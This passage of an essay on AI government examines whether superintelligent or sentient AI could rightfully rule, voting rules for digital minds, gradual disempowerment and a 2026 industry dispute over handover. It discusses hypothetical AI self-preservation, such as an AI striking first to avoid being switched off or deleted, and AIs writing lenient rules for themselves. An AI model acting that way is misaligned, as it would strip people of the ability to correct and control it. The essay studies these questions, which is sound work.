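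Kolt also worries that AIs might write lenient rules for themselves. Claude models have already written first-draft text for parts of the constitution that governs their behaviour, at Anthropic's invitation.

A superintelligence might also enforce the law perfectly. If it punished every small offence, people could no longer show that a law was unjust by breaking it. In 1930 Gandhi marched to the sea and made salt in defiance of British law, and thousands of Indians did the same. A government that detected every offence immediately could have arrested each person before others heard about the protest.

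An AI that controls the valves doesn't need to issue an order. It can cut off each house at 80 litres, so nobody can disobey. Lazar imagines a whole online society that works this way, which he calls Pre-Emptopolis. Its rulers need no police or published laws, because nobody can break a rule. He argues that they would still need a right to govern, perhaps more urgently than other rulers, because their subjects might never notice the rules and would have little chance to resist them. This is also a problem for anyone who takes obedience as a sign of consent, since people who can't disobey haven't agreed to anything by complying.

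### What if only results matter?

Instrumentalists about democracy would say that most of these objections are irrelevant. The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, and that people should have whatever system produces the best results over time. On this view, people should keep democracy as long as it works better than the alternatives. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, partly because its leaders need votes. An AI that already cared about hungry people wouldn't need that incentive.

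Adelstein's case for handing control to reflective AIs depends largely on this view. Rost calls it the strongest defence of AI government, but argues that it leads to a regress. People need good ways to measure results before they can know that the AI's are better. But judging those measures might require the same superior understanding that led people to consider the AI in the first place. People could therefore be unable to tell whether the AI was ruling well, even if it was.

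Instrumentalists also have to show that the AI should decide and not just advise. Suppose the council makes the right decision 60 times in 100 on its own and 90 times with the AI's advice, while the AI would do so 95 times. Advice alone would then provide 30 of the 35 extra right decisions, and giving the AI the final say would add only 5. Instrumentalists have to show that those 5 justify the risk of giving up control, which may be true if they include the decisions that matter most.

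People who value democracy for its own sake must instead explain why having a say is valuable even when it leads to worse decisions, perhaps by appealing to equality, and how bad those decisions can get before the harm should outweigh that value. They can agree with Lazar that emergencies are an exception, but a superintelligence could make that exception very large. More than a million people die on the world's roads every year, and few countries treat this as an emergency. If an AI could prevent nearly all those deaths by imposing traffic rules that voters kept rejecting, a defender of democracy would have to say whether the voters should still get their way.

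## An AI as one sentient being among equals

The voters who kept rejecting the AI's traffic rules could say, without claiming to know better, that the AI is one being among billions and that nobody put it in charge. This objection is more favorable to AI than most, because people who make it can accept that a superintelligence might have feelings and might matter as much as a person does. They reject only the idea that being cleverer would place it above everyone else.

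The argument has four steps:

1. A being has moral status because it is sentient, or because it is a person, which in philosophy means a being that can reason, act for reasons and think of itself as lasting over time.
2. Greater intelligence does not raise that status.
3. Beings of equal status have no natural right to command one another.
4. Therefore a superintelligence has no natural right to command anyone.

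A natural right to command is one that a being has solely because of what it is, like the right kings once claimed by birth. The argument does not settle whether people could appoint an AI, as they appoint judges.

### Does status grow with intelligence?

The philosopher Peter Singer, in *All Animals Are Equal*, supports the first two steps by arguing that we should give the same weight to the same interest, whoever has it. A pain of a given strength therefore counts equally in a professor, a child or a pig. People differ in intelligence and kindness, so we would have to give up equality if it required them to be alike in these ways. Singer therefore treats equality as a rule about how to treat people, which no discovery about their abilities could refute. A *Study Guide* to his book traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who pointed out in 1789 that a grown horse is more rational than a month-old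 baby and said that what matters is whether a being can suffer.

Singer also quotes an 1809 letter, the *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire*, in which Jefferson wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him "Lord of the person or property of others". Jefferson did not live by this principle, since he owned slaves, but it is very close to what the voters want to tell the AI.

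Singer's rule compares interests, though, which can differ in strength. If an AI could suffer far more intensely than any human, its suffering would count for more, even though the AI would have no higher rank. Equal consideration also doesn't mean equal treatment. Singer says that children need to learn to read, while pigs may need only food, company and room to run. A sentient AI might need something different, such as a promise that nobody will delete it.

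Many philosophers think that persons have a status that other animals lack, usually because persons are rational. They have to explain why more rational persons don't have a higher status. The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2014), in *Rationality, Equal Status and Egalitarianism*, calls this problem the "status trilemma". Three claims look plausible but can't all be true: status depends on how much of certain traits a person has, people have these traits to different degrees, and people have equal status.

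John Rawls argued in 1971 that people with unequal abilities can still be moral equals. He thought that anyone whose sense of justice passes a fairly low threshold is a "moral person" and is owed justice, and that someone well past it is owed no more. Similarly, every point inside a circle is equally inside it, even though some points are nearer the centre. Philosophers call such an all-or-nothing trait a range property. Floris (2023), in *Contingency, arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, reports wide agreement that range properties are among the most promising answers to the problem of unequal abilities.

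Critics ask why differences above the threshold shouldn't matter. If rationality gives people their status because it is valuable, more of it should be more valuable. Christiano adds that people have traditionally given God and the angels a higher status than humans because of their vastly greater reason, so the idea of a status above ours is at least familiar.

Emil Andersson, in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality*, replies that Rawls was answering the narrower question of what terms are fair for people who cooperate. Anyone who can understand and keep fair terms qualifies for them. Andersson adds that ability above that level depends on luck, so it is no reason to rank people. On this view, a superintelligence that could keep an agreement would qualify just as a plumber does, and its extra intelligence would not entitle it to anything more. However, the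 defence covers only fair cooperation, so it doesn't show that the AI and the plumber are equal for every moral purpose.

Ian Carter (2011), in *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, suggests that respecting people means treating them as "opaque", without measuring what goes on inside them. Christiano objects that this rule lets us look inside someone to check that they pass the first threshold but forbids us to look for a second. The rule would also be hard to apply to an AI, because its developers need to examine its inner workings to find out whether it is safe, and they would almost inevitably learn how clever it was in the process.

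Allen Buchanan and Jeff McMahan have argued about whether a second threshold could exist. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagines "supra-persons", who exceed us mentally by more than we exceed the cleverest animals. Suppose everyone agrees that killing one innocent person is permissible only if it saves about 1,000 others from being murdered. McMahan finds it plausible that it could then be permissible to kill one ordinary person to save only 900 supra-persons, while killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

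Buchanan replies that improving someone's reasoning would produce an enhanced person with the same moral status as any other person. People already differ greatly in ability, and this doesn't tempt us to rank their moral status. McMahan suspects Buchanan is right about simple improvements. But he points out that our self-consciousness seems to have emerged from improvements to abilities animals already had, so further improvements might produce something equally new. For example, supra-persons might directly experience another being's feelings while still thinking about them from their own point of view, which could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us. He calls the idea that there is one threshold, with all of us safely above it, "too congenial to be true", but admits that his speculations prove nothing. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*,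 also thinks Buchanan's response fails.

The second step is therefore plausible but unproven. An AI that was only a faster and more accurate reasoner would probably have no higher status than a person, but one with some morally important ability that we lack might have a higher status. Even then, McMahan's numbers would only make it harder to justify sacrificing the AI. They wouldn't give it a right to tell anyone what to do.

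### The view that greater minds matter more

Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI market research firm Emerj, thinks humanity should aim to build a "worthy successor". He means an AI so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly have it control the government and decide the future of life in our place. It would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers. He doesn't want companies to race to build AI, because a successor that felt nothing could replace us and leave a universe in which nothing mattered to anyone.

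Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain more carefully how an AI's claims could exceed ours. They distinguish a "super-patient", which has a higher moral status than a human, from a "super-beneficiary", which gets far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. Anyone who accepts Singer's rule might have to give a super-beneficiary most of the world's resources, even if its moral status were no higher than ours, because it would benefit more from them.

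A digital mind could be a super-beneficiary in many ways. It could need less energy than a person. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A digital mind could also think thousands of times faster than we do and fit thousands of years of experience into one, although the extra speed would need extra hardware. And it might feel more pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Designers could build minds whose pleasures were as intense as the pain of the worst torture.

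If wellbeing consists in getting what you want, designers would have an even easier job, because they could build a mind that wanted only for there to be at least fourteen stars. Few people would feel obliged to give up their homes for billions of minds like that. This may be a reason to doubt that satisfying just any desire makes a life go well.

Under the simplest form of utilitarianism, people should give everything to the super-beneficiaries and die out if they are no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise. If digital minds got 99.99% of all resources and humans got 0.01%, a utilitarian would consider the result almost as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world much richer.

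These arguments are about who should get what, but Faggella's conclusion is about who should rule. A patient with a rare disease may have a good claim to most of a hospital's drug budget, but that is no reason to make her the hospital's director. Faggella could reply that a worthy successor would also be the best judge of how to use the universe. But then his argument, like Plato's, would rest on the ruler's judgement, and the successor's greater value would add nothing to its right to rule.

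### From equal status to an equal say

Equal consideration doesn't by itself rule out being governed by someone else. One reader of Singer's argument points out that a defender of slavery could claim to give slaves' interests full weight and say that slavery was good for them. Most people who believe in equality would say the defender had missed the point, even before checking whether that claim was true. The third step is supposed to supply what the defender missed.

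As it stands, the third step is false. A six-year-old has the same moral status as her mother, but her mother may still send her to bed. Moral status doesn't guarantee a vote either. A dog can suffer, and its owner wrongs it by kicking it, but nobody thinks dogs should vote. A supporter of AI rule could say that a superintelligence would be to us what a mother is to her child. In a related point, Adelstein notes that we stop children from voting and that most voters know little about what they vote on.

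The best reply is that parents have authority because small children can't yet run their own lives, not because parents are cleverer. A brilliant physicist has no such authority over an ordinary adult, however large the gap in intelligence. So we could replace the third step with the claim that nobody has a natural right to command a being who can run its own life. This makes the argument stronger because it no longer relies on equal status. Even if McMahan's supra-persons or Faggella's successor ranked above us, they would have no natural right to command competent adults.

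The weak point is now the word "can". Whether someone can run her own life depends partly on the world she lives in, and a world full of superintelligent AIs might be too dangerous or confusing for any human to manage. But we already have a way of dealing with adults who can't manage their affairs, and it grants much less than a right to govern everyone. A court hears evidence and appoints a guardian, often for some matters only, and the person can ask the court to end the arrangement.

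None of this explains why competent beings should have an equal say in decisions that affect them all. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals. But they disagree about what equal treatment requires, and each tends to understand her own interests better than other people's. If one person decided for everybody, her decisions would probably favour people like her, and the others could reasonably doubt that she had counted them as equals. They can all see that an equal vote treats them as equals, whatever else they disagree about.

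An AI might be less biased than any human, which would weaken part of his argument. But people would still need to see that it was unbiased, and they might not be able to check. A sentient AI would also have interests, perhaps in electricity or in not being deleted, so like a human ruler it would be deciding between its own interests and ours.

Niko Kolodny offers a different reason in *The Pecking Order* (2023). He thinks people have a claim not to be set beneath another person in a hierarchy of power and authority. Elected officials have power over us too, but everyone has the same opportunity to influence who holds office and what those officials do, which makes their power easier to accept.

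Kolodny's view has the odd consequence that becoming a person would give an AI a claim to better treatment and also make its rule over others more objectionable. If an AI had no inner life, people under its control would not be inferior to it in his sense, because it would not be a person. They might still be inferior to the company that built it. If the AI were a person, it would be their superior, and they would have a complaint against it directly.

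### The evidence that an AI can feel anything

An AI that felt nothing would have no interests to weigh under Singer's rule. If status requires sentience, such an AI would have no claim of its own to a vote or to anything else. It could still hold an office that people had created, as a water board does.

Nobody has shown that an AI system is sentient, and there is no agreed test. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed the features that matter in each of the main scientific theories of consciousness and checked AI systems against them. They found that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with those features. Their method assumes that a computer running the right program could be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts this and thinks consciousness may depend on being alive.

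Asking an AI whether it is conscious doesn't help much. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself a 15 to 20% chance of being conscious, but models learn from a lot of human writing about feelings, so they could make such claims whether or not they felt anything. Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey ran a more direct experiment in 2025. He planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This suggests that models have some limited access to their own states, but a system could monitor itself without feeling anything.

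In 2025 Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts, many of whom work on digital minds and may therefore take the possibility more seriously than most scientists do. The median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2100. Anthropic, in its constitution for Claude, calls Claude's moral status deeply uncertain. AI companies have conflicting interests in this question, because a product that may have feelings sounds impressive but could be awkward to own, sell and switch off.

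### Eighty billion votes

Suppose that digital minds do turn out to be sentient persons, and that people accept them as equals. There are 8 billion humans and, after some years of copying, 80 billion digital minds. If each being has one vote, the digital minds have

80 / (8 + 80) = 91%

of the votes. The argument began by denying that an AI had any right to rule, and it has ended by putting AIs in charge.

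Adelstein welcomes this result and would bring about a handover by giving digital minds the vote. He sees this as part of the liberal tradition, which has often extended rights to beings it once excluded. He argues that with so many digital minds, preventing a handover would require disenfranchising most of the population. Shulman and Bostrom agree that ordinary democratic principles would entitle such a majority to political control, including control over property law and welfare payments.

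If there were a million digital minds and their number doubled every month, they would outnumber humans in 13 months. Human populations take generations to change that much, which gives everyone time to adjust.

A reader of the Forethought essay objects that giving political rights to digital minds, even virtuous ones, doesn't settle who holds power. This seems right, because if a company could run a new copy for ten dollars on election day, it could buy a million extra votes for ten million dollars and choose what the new voters believed. The votes of the 80 billion might then amount to ballot-stuffing for one candidate, though each voter could still be a sentient being with interests that deserved protection.

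Weighting votes by the probability of sentience wouldn't solve the problem. If people thought each digital mind had a 20% chance of being sentient, they might give it a fifth of a vote. The digital minds would then have 16 billion of the 24 billion votes, or two-thirds. But copies of one model are probably either all sentient or all not, so this system would either give each sentient copy a fifth of the vote it deserved or give two-thirds of all votes to systems that aren't sentient.

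The table compares some possible rules. For the second row, suppose that the 80 billion digital minds are copies of 1,000 originals, with 80 million copies of each.

| Rule | Humans' share of the votes | Value of one digital mind's vote |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per being | 9% | 1 |
| One vote per lineage, shared by all copies | Almost 100% | 1/80,000,000 |
| Digital minds capped at half of all votes | 50% | 1/10 |
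| Separate chambers that must both agree | 100% of one chamber | 1, in its own chamber |
| Private rights but no votes | 100% | 0 |

Voting by lineage would stop a company from gaining votes by making copies on election day. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar rule, in which anyone who duplicates himself has to share his vote with the duplicates. They ask whether we would accept this rule for humans who could copy themselves, and we probably would. The rule is fair to copies that still think alike. But two copies that have lived apart for twenty years may have no more in common than sisters do, and nobody would make sisters share a vote. Developers could also get around the rule by slightly changing each copy and calling it a new original.

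A cap on digital minds' share of the vote is simpler, but the number is hard to justify. If digital minds outnumber humans ten to one and are capped at half of all votes, each one's vote counts for a tenth of a human's. If their population doubles, it counts for a twentieth. Few people could explain to a digital mind why its vote should shrink because more digital minds had come into existence. Supporters of a cap would also want to explain how it differs from the rule in the original American constitution that counted a slave as three-fifths of a person when allocating seats in Congress, even though slaves couldn't vote.

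Separate chambers would let each group block laws that the other wanted. This would protect a human minority and address Thomas Christiano's worry that a democracy loses some of its authority over a minority that always loses. Northern Ireland has a related arrangement, in which some decisions need support from both unionists and nationalists, and the two sides must govern together. This has helped keep the peace, but disputes left the province without a working government from 2017 to 2020 and again from 2022 to 2024. If an AI's makers could reward the voters in its chamber with computing power, the human veto would also be worth buying or abolishing.

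### Limiting the number of digital minds

All of these rules try to correct the voting after the copies exist, but people could instead limit the number of copies. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would surely limit how often people used it, perhaps by issuing permits or by requiring parents to set aside enough money to raise each child. If such a limit would be fair to humans, a similar one could be fair to digital minds. Limiting the number of copies also wrongs fewer beings than capping their votes, because a mind that nobody has created can't complain that it has no vote.

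Limits on the number of digital minds would need enforcement everywhere, since a country that ignored them could soon have the largest electorate in the world. They would also prevent a lot of good if happy digital minds are as valuable as Shulman and Bostrom think. But people could raise a limit later, whereas they couldn't lower it without deleting someone.

Designers might instead try to solve the problem by creating digital minds that want humans to keep their rights. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a large majority of such minds could keep a compromise stable. They also ask whether it is acceptable to engineer someone's preferences to obtain their consent. Parents teach children to respect their elders, but many people would object to parents who altered a child's genes to guarantee that respect. Christiano's equal vote would also have little point if the population were built to agree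 with its makers.

Others would rather not create such minds at all. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, a forum post, quotes the institute's declaration that nobody should give AI systems legal personhood or design them so that they deserve it. The rule about design matters more, because denying personhood to a being that deserved it would repeat an old injustice, while a ban on building that being would harm nobody who existed. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* argues that prevention might also attract more support than a campaign for digital minds' rights, which would provoke fierce opposition from people who put humans first. But nobody knows how to tell whether an AI built to a given design would deserve personhood, so a company could break the ban without knowing it.

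### Rights to property but not to vote

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs some private rights, such as the rights to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. The proposal is meant to keep humans safe, so it doesn't depend on AIs being sentient. If people can switch off an AI or change its goals whenever they like, the AI may do best by attacking first, and people who know this may do best by switching it off before it can. An AI that could trade and keep what it earned would have something to lose from a fight. For example, the waterworks AI might accept the council's orders because the council gave it computing time in return, which it could save and use for its own purposes.

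The plan is more convincing for AIs that need people than for a superintelligence, which might gain more by taking people's resources than by trading for them. But it does separate two claims that are combined in the copying problem, since a being can have a right to keep its earnings and to go to court without having a right to govern. Foreign residents in most countries are in roughly this position, although they can usually vote in their home country, and many can become citizens.

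The arrangement might not stay fair to a sentient AI. In 1882 Parliament gave married women in England the right to own property separately from their husbands, but no woman could vote in a parliamentary election until 1918. Over the years, women's ownership of property made it harder to justify denying them a say in how Parliament taxed it. Digital minds that worked, paid taxes and obeyed the law could also object to having no say in how they were taxed.

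Humans might not stay in control either. *personhood for digital minds is good*, a post on LessWrong, points out that companies can't vote but still lobby officials, often to gain advantages at everyone else's expense. Digital minds with money could do the same. If they started with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 20% a year while humans' grew by 5%, they would own half of the total after about 34 years. They could then fund the political parties, own the newspapers and employ most workers without ever running for office.

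## Handover without a decision: the dispute of 2026

Digital minds could buy that kind of influence only if they owned property. But AI systems with no feelings and no money could end up running most of public life because people kept giving them more work. This could happen even if nobody voted for it and none of the systems wanted it.

### Why governments and companies need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this could happen. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of votes and consumer choice, and partly because institutions can't run without people. Companies need staff, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, emigrate or refuse orders if they are treated badly enough.

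AI could make most of these people unnecessary. If taxes on wages bring in half of a government's revenue, a long general strike would ruin it, so it has good reason to keep workers content. If machines did nearly all the work and wage taxes brought in only 2%, the government could ignore the strike. Some rulers who live on oil money are already close to this position. Citizens might still have the vote, but they would have lost much of what deters a government from ignoring or abolishing elections.

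Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of influence in one area to cause losses in others. People who earn nothing have little to offer a political party, and politicians who don't need them have less reason to protect their incomes. Anyone who keeps people involved may also fall behind. For example, an army that waits for a human to approve each shot could lose to one that fires without approval.

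### One company, step by step

In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, applies similar reasoning to companies. OpenAI published the essay on 18 November with a note that the views are his own. The version in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate contracts, invest the money and run the factories. If the company outperforms rivals whose staff use AI as an aid, and people only slow it down, its managers and owners have a strong reason to step back.

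Suppose a company makes pumps. At first its AI drafts contracts and a sales manager signs them, usually without changes. Then a rival lets its AI sign contracts and starts winning orders because the AI replies within a minute. So the pump maker lets its own AI sign anything under $100,000, and later anything under $10 million. The AI also takes over design, and when the engineers who could have checked its work retire, nobody replaces them. The board still meets, but the AI writes the reports the directors read, and directors who reject its advice usually lose money. Shareholders could vote to bring back human managers, but most of the shares belong to pension funds, whose own AIs advise against it.

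Every step makes sense for the company. Ball points out that no AI has to rebel and no owner has to want people to lose power. If this happened throughout the economy, the market might come to serve machines' demands as much as people's. Life could still be pleasant, and Ball compares people in this future to passengers in a very nice car who have no say in where it goes. Adelstein would welcome a gradual handover, but only to AIs that met his conditions, and nobody at the pump company has checked whether its AIs do.

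### Objections to the mechanism

If no "we" decides where civilisation goes, as Ball accepts, it is fair to ask what people would lose in a handover to AI. He replies that human beings collectively still come first in world affairs, because no other species seriously competes with them for control of resources. People can therefore be in control as a group even when they disagree about what to do.

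The job market is another reason for doubt. In his lecture at Harvard in October, Ball said that someone who believed in this mechanism five or ten years ago, and was told what today's AI can do, would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he also admitted he could be wrong. He said that if autonomous companies began to beat human ones, liberalism might have to abandon many of its basic principles. Employment figures show that the process is slower than some expected, but they can't rule it out, because the mechanism needs AI that does nearly everything better than a person using AI.

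People could also live on what they own. Norway gets a great deal of money from oil and is still a democracy, so a government doesn't have to neglect citizens whose work it could do without. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army. Nobody has seen what happens to property rights when owners contribute so little work that the state would lose almost nothing by taking their property.

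A better objection is that people would have AI too. If every resident had an AI that really served her, it could warn her that people were losing control and help her organise against it. The argument for gradual disempowerment seems to depend on AI being clever enough to run the economy but unable to help people coordinate.

Even if the pump company knew about the problem, it would lose orders if it alone kept its managers, so it would need a law that bound its competitors as well. Parliament passed this kind of law when it restricted child labour in Victorian mills. Before then, a mill that stopped employing children would have had higher costs than its rivals. A law requiring human approval for large contracts would be harder to enforce, since a company could comply by paying someone to click "approve" all day, and foreign companies might ignore it. It would also have to pass while governments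 still needed their voters.

### Altman, Wang and a conversation in San Francisco

On 11 November 2026, Teslo wrote about an unnamed employee of a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He told her he didn't prefer this outcome but couldn't see another once superintelligence existed, and that he was more afraid of everyone dying. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and had already found this view common. She calls it "handoverism" and can't see what democracy would mean in such a world.

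The employee expected a handover without really wanting one. Ball describes the industry's silent consensus in the same way, saying that people agree human control will end, or at least can't imagine how it would survive, but don't agree that this is good.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been talking about human control for months. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reports his podcast remarks, which people took to be aimed at Amodei. In September he told Axios (2026) and a conference audience that OpenAI was "very proudly on team humanity". On 18 November, the day OpenAI published Ball's essay, Altman said that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both thought handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He said such a handover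 could happen by accident or by design. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* also quotes him as saying it would be "very bad" if AI companies treated the next four years like the last four.

Alexandr Wang of Meta joined the dispute on 22 November, after the Anthropic mathematician claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" and that the industry would probably have to depart from its default path. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, complained that Wang had neither described an alternative nor said that Meta would slow down. Fithian favors an immediate halt to training new frontier models and a negotiated deal with China, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

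OpenAI made a more definite proposal by the end of the month. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, because even a perfectly aligned one might be beyond human control. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold, which OpenAI would define partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

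The proposal would restrain OpenAI too, but it would most restrain the leading company, which many people thought was Anthropic. A cap on intelligence would also do little to protect the pump company's managers, because an AI no cleverer than the sales manager could still replace her if it was cheaper and answered in a minute.

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all profit when customers hand more work to AI. They lose no money by saying that people should stay in charge, unless saying so changes what they sell.

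### The Axios report and Amodei's denial

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. She relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, who said that a consensus had formed "among some employees" that people will, and often should, safely hand over authority. It is unclear how many employees that means. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

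Mills also listed public statements by Amodei. In February he told the New York Times that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. He told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed to defend democracy. In 2024 he said that AI systems might lead research and give orders to human scientists, and his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

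Amodei replied the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will" to AI. He also compared government by AI to autocracy and distinguished governing from automating tasks. He said that if he believed in a handover, he would have argued for it in public, as he had for other unpopular views.

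He added that it may make sense to slow or even stop some uses of AI that would seriously disrupt jobs. He accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control but sell much the same products. On autonomous weapons, he pointed to Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon and said no other AI company had taken the same risk.

The report and the denial can both be true, because Mills's sources described the views of some employees and Amodei described his own. He also had commercial reasons to deny the report firmly, whether or not he meant it. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares fell below their first-day price that Wednesday, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Mills's first report says that some AI leaders fear talk of handover will feed a political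 backlash. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible candidate for president, had already taken up the issue, saying that God gave dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents."

Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He also thinks the report's reference to "top AI executives" largely reflects a line that OpenAI often puts out.

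The awkward exception is an old Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit and contains the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes more of the slide in his newsletter, Obsolete, and attributes the slide to Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. The phrase appears in brackets in a question about what Anthropic's vision for a better world should be in 5, 10 or 15 years. Kaplan could have been stating a goal, summing up a view for discussion or making a joke. Lovely has asked Amodei whether he and Kaplan disavow it.

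Nobody has a reliable figure for how many AI researchers favour handover. Ball told Mills that the view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but he was describing his impression of people he knows, and he added that they don't always think it is good. Teslo relies on her own conversations. In 2023 the researcher Andrew Critch said, from memory, that over 5% of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction argued that human extinction from AI was morally acceptable, and that about another 5% argued it would be good. Those people were defending succession, which most supporters of handover reject.

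### The critics who see no other plan

Williams doesn't believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz accepts it but thinks it settles little because no company has a better plan. He says the companies know that handover is unpopular and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that someone, perhaps the AIs, will think of something.

He gives the example of Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, who wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Barak says this won't succeed on the current path without a cap on the pace of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, also rejects the silent consensus. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon is less sure that rejecting it helps. He writes that opposing a handoff in principle is easy, but that organisations keep giving more of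 themselves to AI, whatever they first intended.

Lovely argues that a democratic process would start by asking the public whether to build such powerful AI, and that Amodei has already made that choice for everyone. Anthropic and a non-profit once asked about 1,000 Americans what should be in Claude's constitution, but the company decided what to do with the answers. In September a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would hand the technology over to the government. He said a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company, and preferred some kind of joint oversight by several democracies, which would take years to set up. Lovely points out that Amodei also thinks AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" could arrive in 2027.

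Lovely, who is writing a book against the effort to replace human labour with AI, sees some merit in the case for handing over particular jobs. He thinks it could become unethical to let human surgeons operate if robots were always better. But he sees a great difference between a patient choosing a robot surgeon and a few technologists making that kind of choice for everyone, permanently.

### When does automating tasks become governing?

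Amodei's line clearly separates a car that drives you to the airport from an AI that governs by setting the income tax. Much of what a state does lies between these two cases.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ended in 2019, used much simpler software than today's AI. It checked for overpaid benefits by averaging a person's yearly income over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would calculate her income as A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including while she was claiming, and the government could demand money she didn't owe. The government unlawfully claimed debts from more than 400,000 people this way.

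The program's results bound people who hadn't chosen it and often couldn't disprove them, and officials had stopped checking each one. Those conditions seem a reasonable test for when automation becomes government. The program met them even though its task was to compare two sets of records and no minister had announced that it would have authority over the unemployed. An AI that designs a cancer drug isn't governing while a human regulator decides whether to approve the drug. If the regulator's AI approves it and nobody reviews the decision, patients are subject to a rule that no person made.

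An increase in volume alone can shift control from people to an AI, even if each decision is the same small task as before. An official who approves 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If an AI sends her 4,000, she has about seven seconds for each, and her signature no longer shows that a person decided anything.

By this test, some of Amodei's examples are hard to classify. The AI economy in his 2024 essay looks much more like government than like driving a car, because deciding what people should be rewarded for is a large part of what legislatures do. But he wrote that the AIs' choices could derive from human values, and voters might adopt such a system and keep the power to change it. Building the next generation of AI is also hard to classify, because it sounds like a technical task but may affect more people than any law. Amodei wants limits on this work, and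 he writes in his post that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

Mowshowitz reports a proposal that would help governments see this happening. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wants companies to report how much of their AI development they have automated. Governments may need these reports more if the companies keep their best models to themselves. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises another Axios report, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, that insiders at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

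Amodei also says in his post that no single decision-maker should settle how much to automate. Governments, companies and consumers would each decide some of it. Free societies usually handle new technologies this way, but Ball and Kulveit think this process could lead to people losing control. Even if Amodei, Altman and Wang are sincere in opposing a handover, their customers could still bring one about by buying what they sell.

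### What the public says

Lovely doubts that any public would vote for AI designed to replace its labour. Polls give this some support, but the results depend heavily on the question asked. In 2019 and 2021, IE University in Spain asked Europeans about AI in government. Three later American polls come from the Pew Research Center, NBC News and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reports the NBC result.

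| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | About 2,500 adults in Europe | Letting an AI make important decisions about running the country | 25% in favour |
| IE University, 2021 | 2,769 people in 11 countries, including China and the US | Having fewer members of parliament and giving their seats to an AI with access to voters' data | 51% of Europeans in favour |
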